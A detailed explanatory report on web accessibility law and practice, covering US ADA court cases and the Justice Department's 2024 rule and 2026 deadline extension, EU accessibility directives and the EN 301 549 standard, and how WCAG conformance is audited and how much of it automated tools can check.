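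The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed this ruling by two votes to one in April 2021. The majority held that a website is not a place of public accommodation. It also found no barrier to using the shops, since Gil could still hand in a prescription at the counter, as he had before. The dissenting judge thought Gil was getting worse service than sighted customers, with longer waits and less privacy. Because the order against Winn-Dixie had expired and there was nothing left to decide, the court vacated its own decision in December 2021, so neither side's reasoning is binding now.

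The effects were still visible in 2026. Nakata (2026) compares recent rulings from three states in *August 2026 Accessibility Legal Update*. A Pennsylvania court dismissed a claim against GoDaddy, which registers and hosts websites, because the company had no physical place that customers could visit. A Florida court ruled against a clothing shop that hadn't defended itself, without requiring a strong connection between the shop and its site. In New York, a blind plaintiff lost because the judge concluded that he had no real intention of returning to the seller's website. He had said he wanted Brazilian leather, which the seller had never stocked. Nakata asks how blind people are supposed to learn what a company sells without searching its website.

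The word "place" supports the narrower reading, and nearly everything on the ADA's list is a physical location. But under that reading, a bookshop with one branch may have to make its website accessible while a far larger online bookseller may not have to. Congress could remove this anomaly by adding websites to the list, but it has not.

### Fair notice in the Domino's case

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, tried at least twice to order a customised pizza from Domino's online, but the company's website and app didn't work with his screen reader. He sued in California in 2016 and asked the court to order Domino's to conform to WCAG 2.0. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza*, the company argued that holding it liable would violate the constitutional principle of fair notice, under which the state cannot hold people to a rule they had no reasonable way of knowing. The Department of Justice had announced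 in 2010 that it was considering web accessibility rules, but by 2017 it had issued none, so no regulation specified which version or level of WCAG Domino's had to meet.

The trial judge agreed, dismissed the case in March 2017 and called on the Department to write the missing rules. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in January 2019. It found a nexus between Domino's physical restaurants and its website and app, because customers used them to order from the restaurants. The ADA requires businesses to communicate effectively with disabled customers, and the Department had taken the position since 1996 that this applied online. The court concluded that Domino's therefore knew its duty, and that the Constitution didn't also entitle it to "a blueprint for compliance".

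The judges added that liability would depend on whether blind customers had full and equal enjoyment of what Domino's sold. Robles wasn't asking them to punish the company for violating WCAG. If Domino's was found liable, the court could then use WCAG to specify the repair. The judges also refused to wait for the Department of Justice, which by then had abandoned its rulemaking. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in October 2019.

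This reasoning is convincing when a customer can't order at all, because Domino's didn't need a technical standard to discover that. It is less helpful to a company whose website mostly works. If the site has 40 pictures with poor text alternatives and one awkward menu, the company can't tell from the general duty whether that is good enough until a judge decides. The flexibility that the Ninth Circuit valued lets a business choose how to comply, but the business also bears the risk of choosing badly.

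When the case returned to the trial court, a new judge ruled in 2021 that the website violated the ADA. Domino's had offered a telephone line as an alternative, but Robles had twice given up after more than 45 minutes on hold. The judge ordered the company to make the site conform to WCAG 2.0 and awarded Robles $4,000 under California law. The parties settled the rest of the case the following year.

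### WCAG as a remedy

By then WCAG was already a normal part of settlements and court orders. An order to "make the website accessible" leaves room for dispute about what that means, whereas WCAG is a published list of criteria with defined levels. In a 2014 agreement with the Department of Justice, the tax preparer H&R Block committed to bringing its website and apps up to WCAG 2.0 Level AA. Later that year the Department reached a similar agreement with Peapod, an online grocery delivery company with no shops. Because Peapod settled, the Department could act on its view that the ADA covers online businesses without having to persuade a judge.

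The Department moved to the newer version without a rule as well. The National Federation of the Blind's *Comments in response to the Interim Final Rule regarding ADA Title II* (2026) point out that the Department had required WCAG 2.1 Level AA in settlements for years. They cite two settlements from 2021, one with the bus service in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, and one with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its website for booking Covid-19 vaccinations.

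Defendants also had a reason to accept WCAG, because a fixed list of requirements let them know when they had finished. These agreements made the guidelines the expected answer to a lawsuit, but a settlement binds only the parties to it. A rival pharmacy could read Rite Aid's agreement and guess what the Department would ask of it, but it had no legal duty to conform to WCAG.

### Fourteen years to a rule

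The Department's 2010 notice covered governments and private businesses. The Department suggested giving them between six months and two years to comply, depending on the content. According to the Department of Justice, about 400 people and organisations commented, and their proposals ranged from immediate compliance to a five-year wait. In 2015 the Department decided to deal with governments and businesses separately. A second notice, for governments only, followed in 2016 and drew about 200 comments, including one from a city that asked for ten years to comply.

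In December 2017, the Department withdrew both notices, saying it was considering whether specific web standards were "necessary and appropriate." The following year it told members of Congress that the ADA still applied to websites, that businesses had flexibility in how they complied, and that failing to meet a voluntary technical standard didn't necessarily mean violating the Act. This position was legally consistent but of little practical help, because the Department no longer planned to explain what would count as compliance.

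The Justice Department restarted its rulemaking in August 2023 with a proposal for state and local governments. In April 2024 it issued the final rule, which adopted WCAG 2.1 Level AA as the standard for their websites and apps. The rule also covers content that a government provides through a contractor, such as a parking app that a company runs for a city.

Advocates had asked for WCAG 2.2, which W3C published two months after the proposal. The Department kept 2.1, which governments and web developers knew better. It also dropped a proposed exception for password-protected course material at public schools and universities, but kept or added five others:

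- archived content that a government keeps only for reference, research or record-keeping and has not changed
- older documents, such as PDFs, unless people still need them to use a service
- posts by outsiders, such as residents' comments on a message board
- password-protected documents about one person's account, such as a water bill
- social media posts from before the compliance date

None of these exceptions would cover the clinic poster on the county's website, because people need it now. Even where no exception applies, a government does not have to do anything that would fundamentally alter its service or impose an undue financial and administrative burden. To rely on this limit, the head of the organisation, or a delegate, must consider all the resources available for the service and put the reasons in writing. The government must still do whatever it can without causing such a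 change or burden.

The Federation supported the rule but not all the exceptions. It objected that the exceptions excuse whole classes of content even when an item would be easy to fix, whereas the undue-burden defence at least requires each government to consider its own resources. The objection is fair, but a blanket exception also spares a small town from assessing thousands of old PDFs one at a time. The Department estimated in its 2024 analysis that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion a year, and that compliance would on average cost governments less than one percent of their revenue. The National Federation of the Blind's *Complaint* (2026) relies on both estimates.

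### The extension of April 2026

On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the Department postponed it through an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also requires WCAG 2.1 Level AA, in a parallel rule for hospitals, clinics and other organisations that receive its funding. That rule falls under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans discrimination by recipients of federal money. On 7 May, HHS (2026) announced its own one-year extension, which took effect on the day of the first HHS deadline.

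| Who must comply | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with a population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts, such as water districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| HHS recipients with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
| HHS recipients with fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

The Department of Justice said it had overestimated the staff and technology that governments would have. Its evidence came mostly from letters. University associations described the staff time needed to prepare, and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small organisations, argued that small governments lacked technical expertise. One school association had surveyed 60 members and found that many worried about hiring, cost and lawsuits. Another association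 feared that schools would rush to comply superficially instead of making lasting improvements.

The Federation sued both departments in a federal court in Maryland on 21 May. It argues in its complaint that none of this was new. The university associations had raised the same burdens in 2023 and said in their 2025 letter that they were preparing to meet the deadlines. The letters from the associations and the Office of Advocacy were almost a year old, so the departments had time to ask the public before changing the dates. HHS also cited a survey by the National Association of Counties that only 18 of more than 3,000 counties answered. The association accepted that the Justice Department's cost estimates were accurate or too high, although they exceeded what the counties had budgeted.

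The letters are good evidence that some public bodies were not ready, but they don't show how many, or whether another year would help. A survey of governments' websites would have been more useful than either side's letters.

In its reasoning, the Department said that generative AI, software that produces text and images, could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale, so governments would need to do more manual work than the Department had expected. A member of Congress had made this point about scientific and mathematical material, where an error in an equation can mislead a student. The Department also noted that governments were using AI to create content that might be inaccessible, such as images without text alternatives.

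The National Federation of the Blind replied that the 2024 deadlines had never depended on a particular technical advance, and that if governments choose tools that produce inaccessible pages, that is a reason to have a standard. The second argument is strong for images, because an employee who generates a picture can write a sentence describing it. It is weaker for a university with decades of scanned physics notes still in use. The Department offered no test results on how well AI tools repaired such material. The Federation said in its comments that simple and inexpensive tools had made the work relatively easy, but it offered no test results to support this either.

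Lawsuits were another reason for the delay. Disabled people can sue governments directly under Title II, so the Department had to change the date in the regulation, because holding off its own enforcement would not have prevented those suits. It argued that the delay would let governments spend money on repairs instead of on lawyers and written claims of undue burden. The Federation answered that governments need to assess whether a burden is undue before they start work, whatever the deadline, and that the same risk of litigation will return in 2027.

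The Department estimated that waiting a year would save $2.775 billion over ten years, in present value, which counts money spent later as costing less. It assumed that governments would spend $16.949 billion on repairs in the first year and $1.99 billion a year on upkeep after that, and it discounted future costs by 7 percent a year. The saving comes from two places:

- Postponing the repairs by a year reduces their present value from $15.840 billion to $14.804 billion, a saving of $1.036 billion.
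- Governments also avoid the upkeep they would have paid for in the second year, which has a present value of $1.738 billion.

More than three-fifths of the saving therefore comes from governments not having to maintain accessible websites for a year, because those websites won't exist yet. The calculation also assumes that no government spends anything on repairs in the first year, although many had already been working towards the 2026 date. The Department said it couldn't quantify the effect on benefits, but its 2024 analysis had estimated that the longer deadlines would produce net benefits of $1.3 billion a year, less than the original deadlines would.

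The Department acknowledged that disabled people might have to ask for accessible versions of documents and wait for them. In 2024 it had said that such requests can involve waiting a long time and giving bank details or Social Security numbers over the telephone. The National Federation of the Blind added that the delay would cover the November 2026 elections, when voters would use government websites to register and to read about candidates.

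### A fixed standard with changeable links

The objection with the widest consequences for rule-writing was that the standards "may change at any time", which led the Department of Justice to conclude that governments could become liable without fair notice. The 2024 rule incorporated the WCAG 2.1 text of June 2018 and gave a permanent link to it. But each criterion in that text links to W3C pages that explain it and list techniques, and W3C keeps revising those pages. In September 2025, for example, it changed the pages for criterion 1.1.1, on text alternatives. Some links lead to advice about WCAG 2.2, and the 2018 document carries a banner saying that it is outdated.

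The National Federation of the Blind replied that the rule says exactly which version applies and that new versions don't become part of it automatically. This reading is better because W3C's explanatory pages aren't binding, and the dated text doesn't change with them. For example, when W3C corrected its contrast formula in 2021, the 2018 text kept the old constant. The Department's evidence doesn't support its statement that the supplementary pages "alter the requirements".

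Its point about practice is stronger. "Equivalent purpose" is open to interpretation, so testers and expert witnesses rely on W3C's current examples. If those examples change, a tester might fail a page in 2028 that a colleague would have passed in 2024, even though the criterion is the same. Without delaying anything, the Department could reduce this risk by archiving the explanatory pages as they stood on a given date and stating that they are only advice.

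A frozen standard also becomes outdated. The 2018 version still contains the criterion that W3C removed as obsolete in 2023, and it lacks the newer criteria on passwords and repeated questions. Section 508 still relies on a text from 2008. Automatic updates would avoid this, but they would let W3C, a private body, change the legal duties of every American county without a vote or a public comment period. Scheduling regular reviews in the law can only limit the problem. The 2024 rule also reduces it by letting governments use other methods that give equal or better access.

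The Department's appeal to fair notice is also odd. Until the new dates arrive, governments remain bound by the ADA's general duties, which contain far less technical detail than any version of WCAG. The Ninth Circuit has held that even those duties give enough notice. The Federation argued in its comments that the extension increases the risk of litigation, because it leaves courts to apply the general duties without the rule's benchmark or its exceptions.

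### After the extension

The new dates may change again. The Department of Justice said it planned to reconsider the substance of the 2024 rule and did not rule out a further delay. According to Nakata, the department's regulatory agenda of 14 August 2026 still lists plans to consider extending the deadlines and then propose making some provisions less burdensome. HHS has announced similar intentions for its own rule. The Federation has asked the Maryland court to find both extensions unlawful, arguing that the departments skipped public comment and gave inadequate reasons.

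For now, governments have to plan for April 2027. *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (Nordqvist, 2026) still gave the 2027 and 2028 deadlines on 28 November. *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) described the extra year as a tight timeline for getting accessibility right. Software companies that sell to cities and counties have the same deadline in practice, because their customers are responsible for what they buy.

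Private businesses have no deadline. The National Federation of the Blind notes that the rulemaking for them never got beyond the 2010 notice, which the Department withdrew. The HHS rule covers private hospitals and medical practices that accept HHS funding, but not ordinary retailers. Retailers are still in roughly the same position as Domino's in 2019. They have a general duty to be accessible but no official technical standard to follow, and they face a real chance of being sued, since plaintiffs filed 3,117 federal lawsuits over business websites in 2025.

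## How European law ties the guidelines to legal duties

An online shop in the European Union has had a legal duty to be accessible since 28 June 2025, whether or not it has a physical branch. Public bodies have had one since 2019. The two EU laws behind these duties state them in general terms and don't mention WCAG in their articles. A separate European standard, EN 301 549, supplies the details by including WCAG's criteria. This is less direct than the American rule for state and local governments, but it allows the EU to adopt a new version of WCAG without amending either law.

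### From a directive to a web page

Both laws are directives, so each member state must pass its own law to achieve the result they require. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/2102* (2016), usually called the Web Accessibility Directive, covers public bodies. Under its main duty, in Article 4, public bodies must take the necessary measures to make their websites and apps more accessible "by making them perceivable, operable, understandable and robust". These are WCAG's four principles without the criteria, so a town council couldn't work out from them whether its grey text was dark enough.

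The council can find the answer in EN 301 549, a standard written jointly by three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). It covers telephones, ticket machines, software and documents as well as websites, and its clauses on web content require WCAG at Level AA. Following the standard is voluntary, but a specific version gains legal effect when the European Commission, the EU's executive, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Under Article 6 of the directive, content that meets the cited version is "presumed to be in conformity" with the Article 4 requirements that the standard covers.

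Because of the presumption, the council doesn't have to argue that its site is perceivable if the site meets the standard. Anyone who disagrees has to show why it isn't. A council can satisfy Article 4 in another way, but then it has to show that its site complies. The presumption isn't absolute, because member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard they think falls short. Under the later directive on private businesses, an authority that restricts a product must report whether the fault lies in the product or in the standard.

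In practice councils have less choice than this suggests, because official monitors test public websites against the standard's requirements. The National Disability Authority (2026), an Irish state body, overstates the law when it writes that a version of the standard "becomes legally binding" once the Commission cites it. But a council that ignored the standard would probably fail its monitor's checks and have to explain itself.

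Member states had until 23 September 2018 to write the Web Accessibility Directive into national law and tell the Commission which bodies would monitor and enforce it. They may set stricter requirements but not weaker ones. The EU wanted a common standard partly for commercial reasons. Several countries already had accessibility rules, but these drew on different versions or levels of the international guidelines, which discouraged small web companies from selling to public bodies abroad.

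Suppose the clinic poster without a text alternative is on an Irish council's website instead of an American county's. National law requires the content to be perceivable, and the cited version of EN 301 549 includes WCAG criterion 1.1.1, so the council can't rely on the presumption of conformity for that page. A blind resident can cite the same criterion as an American could.

### What public bodies must do

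The directive has applied to new public websites since September 2019, to older ones since September 2020 and to apps since June 2021. It doesn't cover public service broadcasters, or non-governmental organisations whose services are neither essential to the public nor specifically for disabled people. Countries may leave out schools and nurseries, apart from essential administrative tasks that parents do online. Some content is exempt as well:

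- office documents, such as PDFs, from before 23 September 2018, unless a current administrative process needs them
- live video and audio, and recordings from before 23 September 2020
- online maps, as long as maps for finding the way come with the essential information in an accessible form
- other people's content that the public body doesn't pay for, develop or control
- some reproductions of heritage items, such as manuscripts whose text no affordable tool can extract
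- intranets from before 23 September 2019, until a substantial revision
- archives that nobody needs for administration or has edited since 23 September 2019.

According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), there was no automated or efficient way to make some of this content accessible. The legislators wanted to reconsider the exemptions as technology improved. In 2026, the US Department of Justice cited a similar technical limitation as a reason to postpone its whole rule, which already exempted much old content. The European approach fits the problem better, because a lack of tools for repairing old scans doesn't justify leaving the fields of a new web form unlabelled.

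Each public body must publish an accessibility statement for its website and for any app, using a model that the Commission provides. The statement must list the content that isn't accessible, give the reasons and point to any accessible alternatives. It must also tell visitors how to report a failure, and link to an official procedure, such as a complaint to an ombudsman, for cases that the body doesn't resolve. Visitors can use the same contact to request information from exempt content, such as a council planning document from 2015. The body has to respond within "a reasonable period of time", but the directive doesn't set a number of days.

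A public body must use the statement to admit specific failures where the people affected are likely to look. But the body writes the statement itself, and although an outsider can check in a minute that it has the required parts, they would have to test the site to find out whether the list of failures is complete.

Public bodies don't have to meet requirements that would impose a disproportionate burden on them. To use this exception, a body must consider its size and resources and compare the costs with the benefits for disabled people, including how often and for how long people use the site. The recitals exclude "lack of priority, time or knowledge" as a reason. They also allow no excuse for buying inaccessible publishing software, because the techniques for making it accessible already exist. A small council might have a case for not captioning hundreds of hours of recorded meetings,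 but it would have none for leaving the poster inaccessible, since fixing that takes a sentence or two of text. The council makes the first assessment itself and must explain in its accessibility statement which requirements it couldn't meet. The national enforcement procedure must include a way to review that assessment.

### Quick checks on many sites, full checks on a few

Countries also have to look for failures without waiting for complaints. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1524* (2018) sets out two methods.

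Simplified monitoring covers many sites but only some of the standard's requirements. The tests must relate to all four principles. They should also cover, as far as automated tests reasonably can, nine kinds of need, such as use without vision, without hearing or with limited cognition. The method's stated purpose is "to detect non-compliance", so a site with no reported failures hasn't been shown to comply.

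In-depth monitoring covers every requirement on far fewer sites. The tester examines the home, login, contact and help pages, the accessibility statement, and at least one page and one downloadable document for each type of service. The tester must also add random pages equal to at least 10 percent of that selection, which makes it harder for a body to prepare only the pages it expects to be tested. If a page is one step in a process, such as applying for a permit, the tester goes through every step and checks the error messages. Countries can also choose to observe disabled people using the site.

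The number of sites depends on population. A country of ten million people has 100 groups of 100,000, which gives these minimums:

| Check | Formula | Calculation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, in 2020–21 and 2022 | 2 per 100,000 people, plus 75 | 2 × 100 + 75 | 275 websites |
| Simplified, each year since 2023 | 3 per 100,000 people, plus 75 | 3 × 100 + 75 | 375 websites |
| In-depth, websites | 5% of the 2020–22 simplified minimum, plus 10 | 0.05 × 275 + 10 = 23.75 | 24 websites |
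| In-depth, apps | 1 per million people, plus 6 | 10 + 6 | 16 apps |

The formula for in-depth website checks uses the original minimum of 275 simplified checks, not the later minimum of 375. The number of in-depth checks therefore stayed at 24 instead of rising to 29.

If monitors picked 24 websites at random and half of them passed, the margin of error for the national pass rate would be about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about five points for a sample of 375. In practice, the samples aren't random. Countries must include different levels of government and kinds of service, and consult disability organisations about which sites to test. They may also give priority to influential sites or those that attract complaints. This is a sensible way to find the failures that matter most, but the pass rate for the chosen sites may not match the rate for the country's public sector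 as a whole.

Comparing countries is harder still, because each one chooses its own tests. The directive called for a "comparable" and "reproducible" method, but the Commission prescribed no tests, to stay neutral between technologies. It requires each country to publish a table matching its tests to the standard's requirements. The tables show where two countries tested different things, but they can't make the results equivalent. Each country also publishes a report every three years, which doesn't have to name the sites it tested. Public bodies receive the details of their own failures so that they can correct them.

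### The European Accessibility Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility Act, applies similar duties to businesses. It covers products that came onto the market after 28 June 2025, including computers, smartphones, e-readers, cash machines, payment terminals and ticket machines. The services it covers are telephone and other electronic communications, access to television and streaming, passenger transport, consumer banking, e-books and e-commerce.

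E-commerce is the broadest of these, because it means selling any product or service to consumers through a website or app. Coverage depends on whether consumers can make a contract online, not on the connection to a physical place that some American courts require. A restaurant chain whose site only displays its menus would probably fall outside the e-commerce rules.

Service businesses are exempt if they are microenterprises, meaning they have fewer than ten employees and either annual turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €2 million. A web shop with eight employees and €3 million in sales can qualify if its balance sheet is small enough, but a shop with twelve employees can't. A blind customer usually can't tell from a website how many people the seller employs. The legislators reasoned that even assessing whether the requirements were disproportionate would be a disproportionate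 burden for such small businesses. Microenterprises that deal in products are still covered, but with less paperwork.

The transition periods mainly cover equipment and contracts. Until 28 June 2030, service providers may keep using products they were already using lawfully before 28 June 2025, and older service contracts may run for up to five years. Countries can let self-service terminals stay in use for up to 20 years, so a ticket machine installed in May 2025 could remain until May 2045. The Act defines a product as something produced through a manufacturing process, so a shop would have difficulty claiming the same grace period for an old website.

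The two directives share the four principles and the presumption of conformity, but they differ in how failures come to light.

| | Web Accessibility Directive | European Accessibility Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Public bodies | Businesses, and public bodies that provide the listed services |
| What the public can read | A statement that lists failures | An explanation of how the service meets the requirements |
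| Routine checks | Minimum samples for every country | Procedures that each country designs |
| Claims of disproportionate burden | Explained in the accessibility statement | Documented, notified to the authority and, for services, renewed at least every five years |
| Complaints | An ombudsman or similar procedure | Courts or administrative bodies |
| Penalties | No specific article | Each country sets its own |

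A business must report its failures to the authorities of every country where it provides the service, but customers only have a right to its account of how it complies, which is less useful to them than a council's accessibility statement. The system also depends on authorities checking what businesses tell them. According to minutes from the Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026), a forum for specialists, the Danish authority said in February that it would not ask for evidence of a disproportionate burden or challenge such claims. If that is still its practice, a Danish company can exempt itself by claiming that the work costs too much.

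Consumers can take action themselves, and organisations can support them, although a country may send them to an administrative body instead of a court. Disability associations have already gone to court in France, where a judgment against the retailer Carrefour set a deadline for its website and app (Wilson, 2026, *EAA*).

### Updating the standard without changing the law

The EU puts the standard's version number in a short Commission decision, not in the directives' general rule on the presumption of conformity. The version can therefore be updated without amending the directives, unlike the frozen text in the American rule, but updates are not automatic. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2048* (2018) has two articles and an annex, which originally listed EN 301 549 V2.1.2. In August 2021, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1339* (2021) replaced that entry with V3.2.1.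 The directive stayed the same, and public bodies still had a dated text to follow, which W3C could not change.

The first edition of EN 301 549, from 2014, used WCAG 2.0, according to arc42's *EN 301 549*. Under the Web Accessibility Directive, a slightly later edition applied until the Commission cited an edition. Since then, the time between a new version of WCAG and its citation has varied greatly.

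| WCAG version | W3C published it | EN 301 549 included it | Commission cited that edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5 June 2018 | August 2018 | 21 December 2018 |
| 2.2 | 5 October 2023 | 2 September 2026 | Expected on 16 December 2026 |

WCAG 2.1 reached the Official Journal in six and a half months. If the Commission keeps to the expected date, WCAG 2.2 will have taken more than three years, with nearly all of that time spent revising the European standard.

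Much of the delay probably came from combining the new web criteria with a much larger revision. The Commission had asked for a standard that would also serve the Accessibility Act, so the drafters had to cover telephone calls, ticket machines and identification by face or fingerprint. Service information et presse's *La version 2 du RAWeb et du RAAM débarque début 2027* (2026), a notice from the Luxembourg government, describes the result as a "synthesis" of nearly 300 pages that is hard to absorb. A separate update of the web clauses might have brought earlier help to people who can't remember passwords.

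The delay affected businesses more than public bodies. The 2021 citation covers only the Web Accessibility Directive, so when the Accessibility Act began to apply in June 2025, no version of EN 301 549 gave a presumption of conformity with it. A shop could sensibly follow V3.2.1, since the legislators wanted the two directives' requirements to match, but it couldn't claim that presumption. The missing citation also delayed enforcement in at least one country. According to the Nordic minutes, the Danish authority was relying on dialogue and planned no active enforcement until the harmonised standards were in place.

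### Where the revision stands

ETSI's draft of the new version, *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025), dates from November 2025. The Nordic Accessibility Community Group noted that some countries had voted against it, but Hidde reports in *New EN 301 549 adopted* that the member states adopted it. ETSI published the final text, V4.1.1, on 2 September 2026. It includes the six criteria that WCAG 2.2 added at Levels A and AA, and a new annex links its clauses to the requirements of the Accessibility Act. A service that identifies people by a biometric feature, such as their face, will no longer be able to offer only another biometric method as the alternative. By November a member of the Nordic group had reported cross-references that point to the wrong places, so the text still needs some correction.

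The published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission verifies that it meets the requirements of both directives (Antonucci Rezende, 2026, *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*, European Disability Forum). The National Disability Authority expects the Commission to cite the standard on 16 December 2026, while Luken (2026), in *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!*, had expected this around 30 November. Until the Commission acts, V3.2.1, which is based on WCAG 2.1, remains the cited version for public bodies. Even specialists can confuse publication with citation. Wilson, for example, dates the Accessibility Act's move to WCAG 2.2 to September, when the standards bodies had only published the text.

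National laws could speed up or slow the change. Luken, who works for the accessibility company Deque, points out that some of these laws cite EN 301 549 without a version number, so a new edition may become the benchmark in those countries without further legislation. Other governments may allow extra time. The Commission has also requested work on five more standards to support the Act.

Testers also need new instructions. Luxembourg plans to publish revised test methods for websites and apps in early 2027. It proposes to structure them more like EN 301 549, partly because a site's conformity score can depend on whether testers use the national method or the standard itself.

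## How conformance is tested and how far testers agree

As in Luxembourg, accessibility scores often depend on the test method. Even for a single web page, a tester has to choose a browser and a screen reader, and decide which menus and error messages to open and how strictly to read a phrase such as "equivalent purpose". On a site with thousands of pages, the tester also has to choose which ones to test.

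### An audit, step by step

W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026) divides an audit into five steps and adds no requirements to WCAG. Suppose the county with the clinic poster hires an auditor to examine its health department's 2,000-page website.

The auditor and the county first agree on the scope. They choose a conformance level, usually AA, and list the browsers and assistive technologies the site has to work with. They can't leave out an awkward part, such as an appointment system that another company runs, because WCAG applies to full pages and complete processes.

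Next, the auditor explores the site and lists the pages that everyone relies on, such as the home and contact pages, and essential tasks, such as booking a vaccination. The list also covers the types of page and the technologies behind them.

In the third step, the auditor uses this list to pick a structured sample, say 80 pages, then adds 10 percent more pages at random, for a total of 88. EU monitors use the same proportion. If one of these pages is part of a process, such as a booking form, the auditor also adds the other pages in that process, such as the confirmation page.

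The fourth step is testing. On the page with the poster, a program flags an image that has no text alternative. The auditor then hides the images so that the browser shows their text alternatives, and judges whether each one serves the same purpose as its image. On the booking form, the auditor moves through the fields with the Tab key, submits the form with a mistake in it and listens to how a screen reader announces the error. If the random pages contain new kinds of content or failure, the structured sample wasn't representative and the auditor must add to it.

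Finally, the auditor reports the scope, the sample and the results. W3C asks for at least one example of each failed criterion, so the report may not list every repair the county needs to make. Keeping copies of the tested pages is optional but helps if someone disputes a result. W3C recommends trials with disabled users but doesn't require them.

The auditor could easily miss the poster. If it isn't in the structured sample, the eight random pages have only an 8 in 1,920 chance (about 0.4 percent) of including it. But a department that posts one notice as a picture has probably posted others, and the auditor is likely to find one of those. Sampling is better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones, so W3C doesn't let owners claim that a whole site conforms when an auditor has checked only a sample of it.

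### Vendors' reports on their own products

A county buying a parking app often relies on the vendor's own account of how accessible the app is. The usual form is the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), from the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association. The vendor marks each criterion "Supports", "Partially Supports", "Does Not Support" or "Not Applicable", and can add remarks. The completed form is called an Accessibility Conformance Report.

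"Supports" means the product meets the criterion "without known defects". A vendor that has hardly tested its app knows of few defects, so it can honestly write "Supports" more often than a competitor that tested thoroughly. Admissions of failure are more credible because a vendor can lose a sale by making them. A remark such as "screen readers do not announce the remaining parking time" also shows that someone tried the app with a screen reader.

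A buyer can learn more from the section on evaluation methods. If it lists the product version, the test dates, the assistive technologies and the testers, the buyer can repeat some of the tests. For example, the county could ask an employee who uses a screen reader to pay for parking and compare the result with the report. If the section lists only "automated tools", most of the criteria may have gone unchecked.

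W3C points out that in-house testers can consult the developers and the design documents, while an outside auditor often has to ask the owner for information. But in-house testers also work for the company that wants the sale. In a 2020 draft on the difficulties of conformance, W3C listed several research findings, including that there was no monitoring process to test whether claims of WCAG compliance are accurate.

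### What automated checks find

Estimates of the share of accessibility failures that software can find range from about an eighth to more than half, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

*Benchmarking web accessibility evaluation tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six tools with human experts on real websites. The tools covered at most half of the success criteria in WCAG 2.0 and found between 14 and 38 percent of the violations the experts identified. Some of the tools that found more violations also raised more false alarms.

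Groves, an accessibility consultant who has built testing tools, criticized both sides of this comparison in *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*. He objected that the experts had no predefined method and that the researchers admitted the experts could make mistakes. He also said that three of the tools didn't test the finished page, which scripts may have changed after it reached the browser. That would make automated testing in general look worse than it was. He still thought the large differences between the tools were informative.

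The UK Government Digital Service tested tools on a page of failures it had created itself, so it didn't have to rely on uncertain experts to identify them. In *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017), its accessibility team checked a page with 143 deliberate failures using ten tools. The best tool found 37 percent of them. Another reached 41 percent when prompts for a person to check were included, and Google's developer tools found 17 percent. Together, the ten tools found 71 percent. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, an April 2018 update with 142 failures and 13 tools, reports that individual tools found 13 to 40 percent, or up to 50 percent with prompts.

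An artificial page can make tools look worse or better than they are. Some of the planted faults, such as long passages in italics, don't violate any Level A or AA criterion, so there was little reason for a tool built to test WCAG to report them. A commenter, Steve Green, pointed out that the page had no date pickers, carousels or custom-built form controls. He said these cause many of the serious failures on real sites and that tools handle them poorly.

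*The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, from Deque, which sells testing tools, gives the highest figure for automated coverage. Deque's automated tests found 57 percent of the 294,958 issues recorded in first-time audits of more than 13,000 pages or page states. By the older measure, the number of criteria, coverage was only 32 percent, since the tests found issues under 16 of the 50 Level A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.1.

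| What counts as 100 percent | Share that programs found |
|---|---|
| Violations that experts identified on real sites (2013) | 14–38%, depending on the tool |
| 143 planted failures (2017) | 17–37% for one tool, 71% for ten together |
| 142 planted failures (2018) | 13–40% for one tool |
| 294,958 issues from audits (2021) | 57% |
| 50 criteria, in the same audits | 32% |

Deque's figure by volume depends heavily on which failures are common. Insufficient contrast, which a program can calculate, made up 30 percent of all issues. Without it, the automated share drops to 46 percent. W3C has since removed criterion 4.1.1, on well-formed code, from WCAG as obsolete. Also excluding that criterion lowers the share to 37 percent, the same as the best tool's score on the British page.

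Deque argues that volume is the better measure because ten unlabelled fields take a developer longer to repair than one. Volume is reasonable for planning repairs but a poor guide to what users experience, because one keyboard trap can stop someone from finishing a task, while ten pale captions may only slow them down. People found all 377 keyboard traps in Deque's data by hand. The total also leaves out any issue that both the program and the auditor missed.

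The makers of a tool can also decide how cautious it should be about reporting violations. Wilco Fiers, who helped lead W3C's work on test rules, explained in a comment on the British study that the fewer false alarms a tool allows, the more violations it will overlook. Deque excludes anything it isn't certain about, which suits developers who run the tests after every change to their code. An expert auditor, who can dismiss false alarms, might prefer a tool that raises more doubtful cases.

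None of these figures measures how likely a page that passes an automated test is to conform. The Web Almanac (2025), an annual study of how people build websites, warns that a perfect score from Lighthouse, Google's testing tool, doesn't guarantee accessibility, and that a score becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

### Language models as testers

Many of the checks that programs could not do before depend on meaning, so language models are well suited to them. In 2020 W3C wrote that image recognition could identify a picture of a paper clip but could not determine that the icon meant "attachment". Current models can interpret an icon together with the surrounding text and code, so this obstacle is now much smaller.

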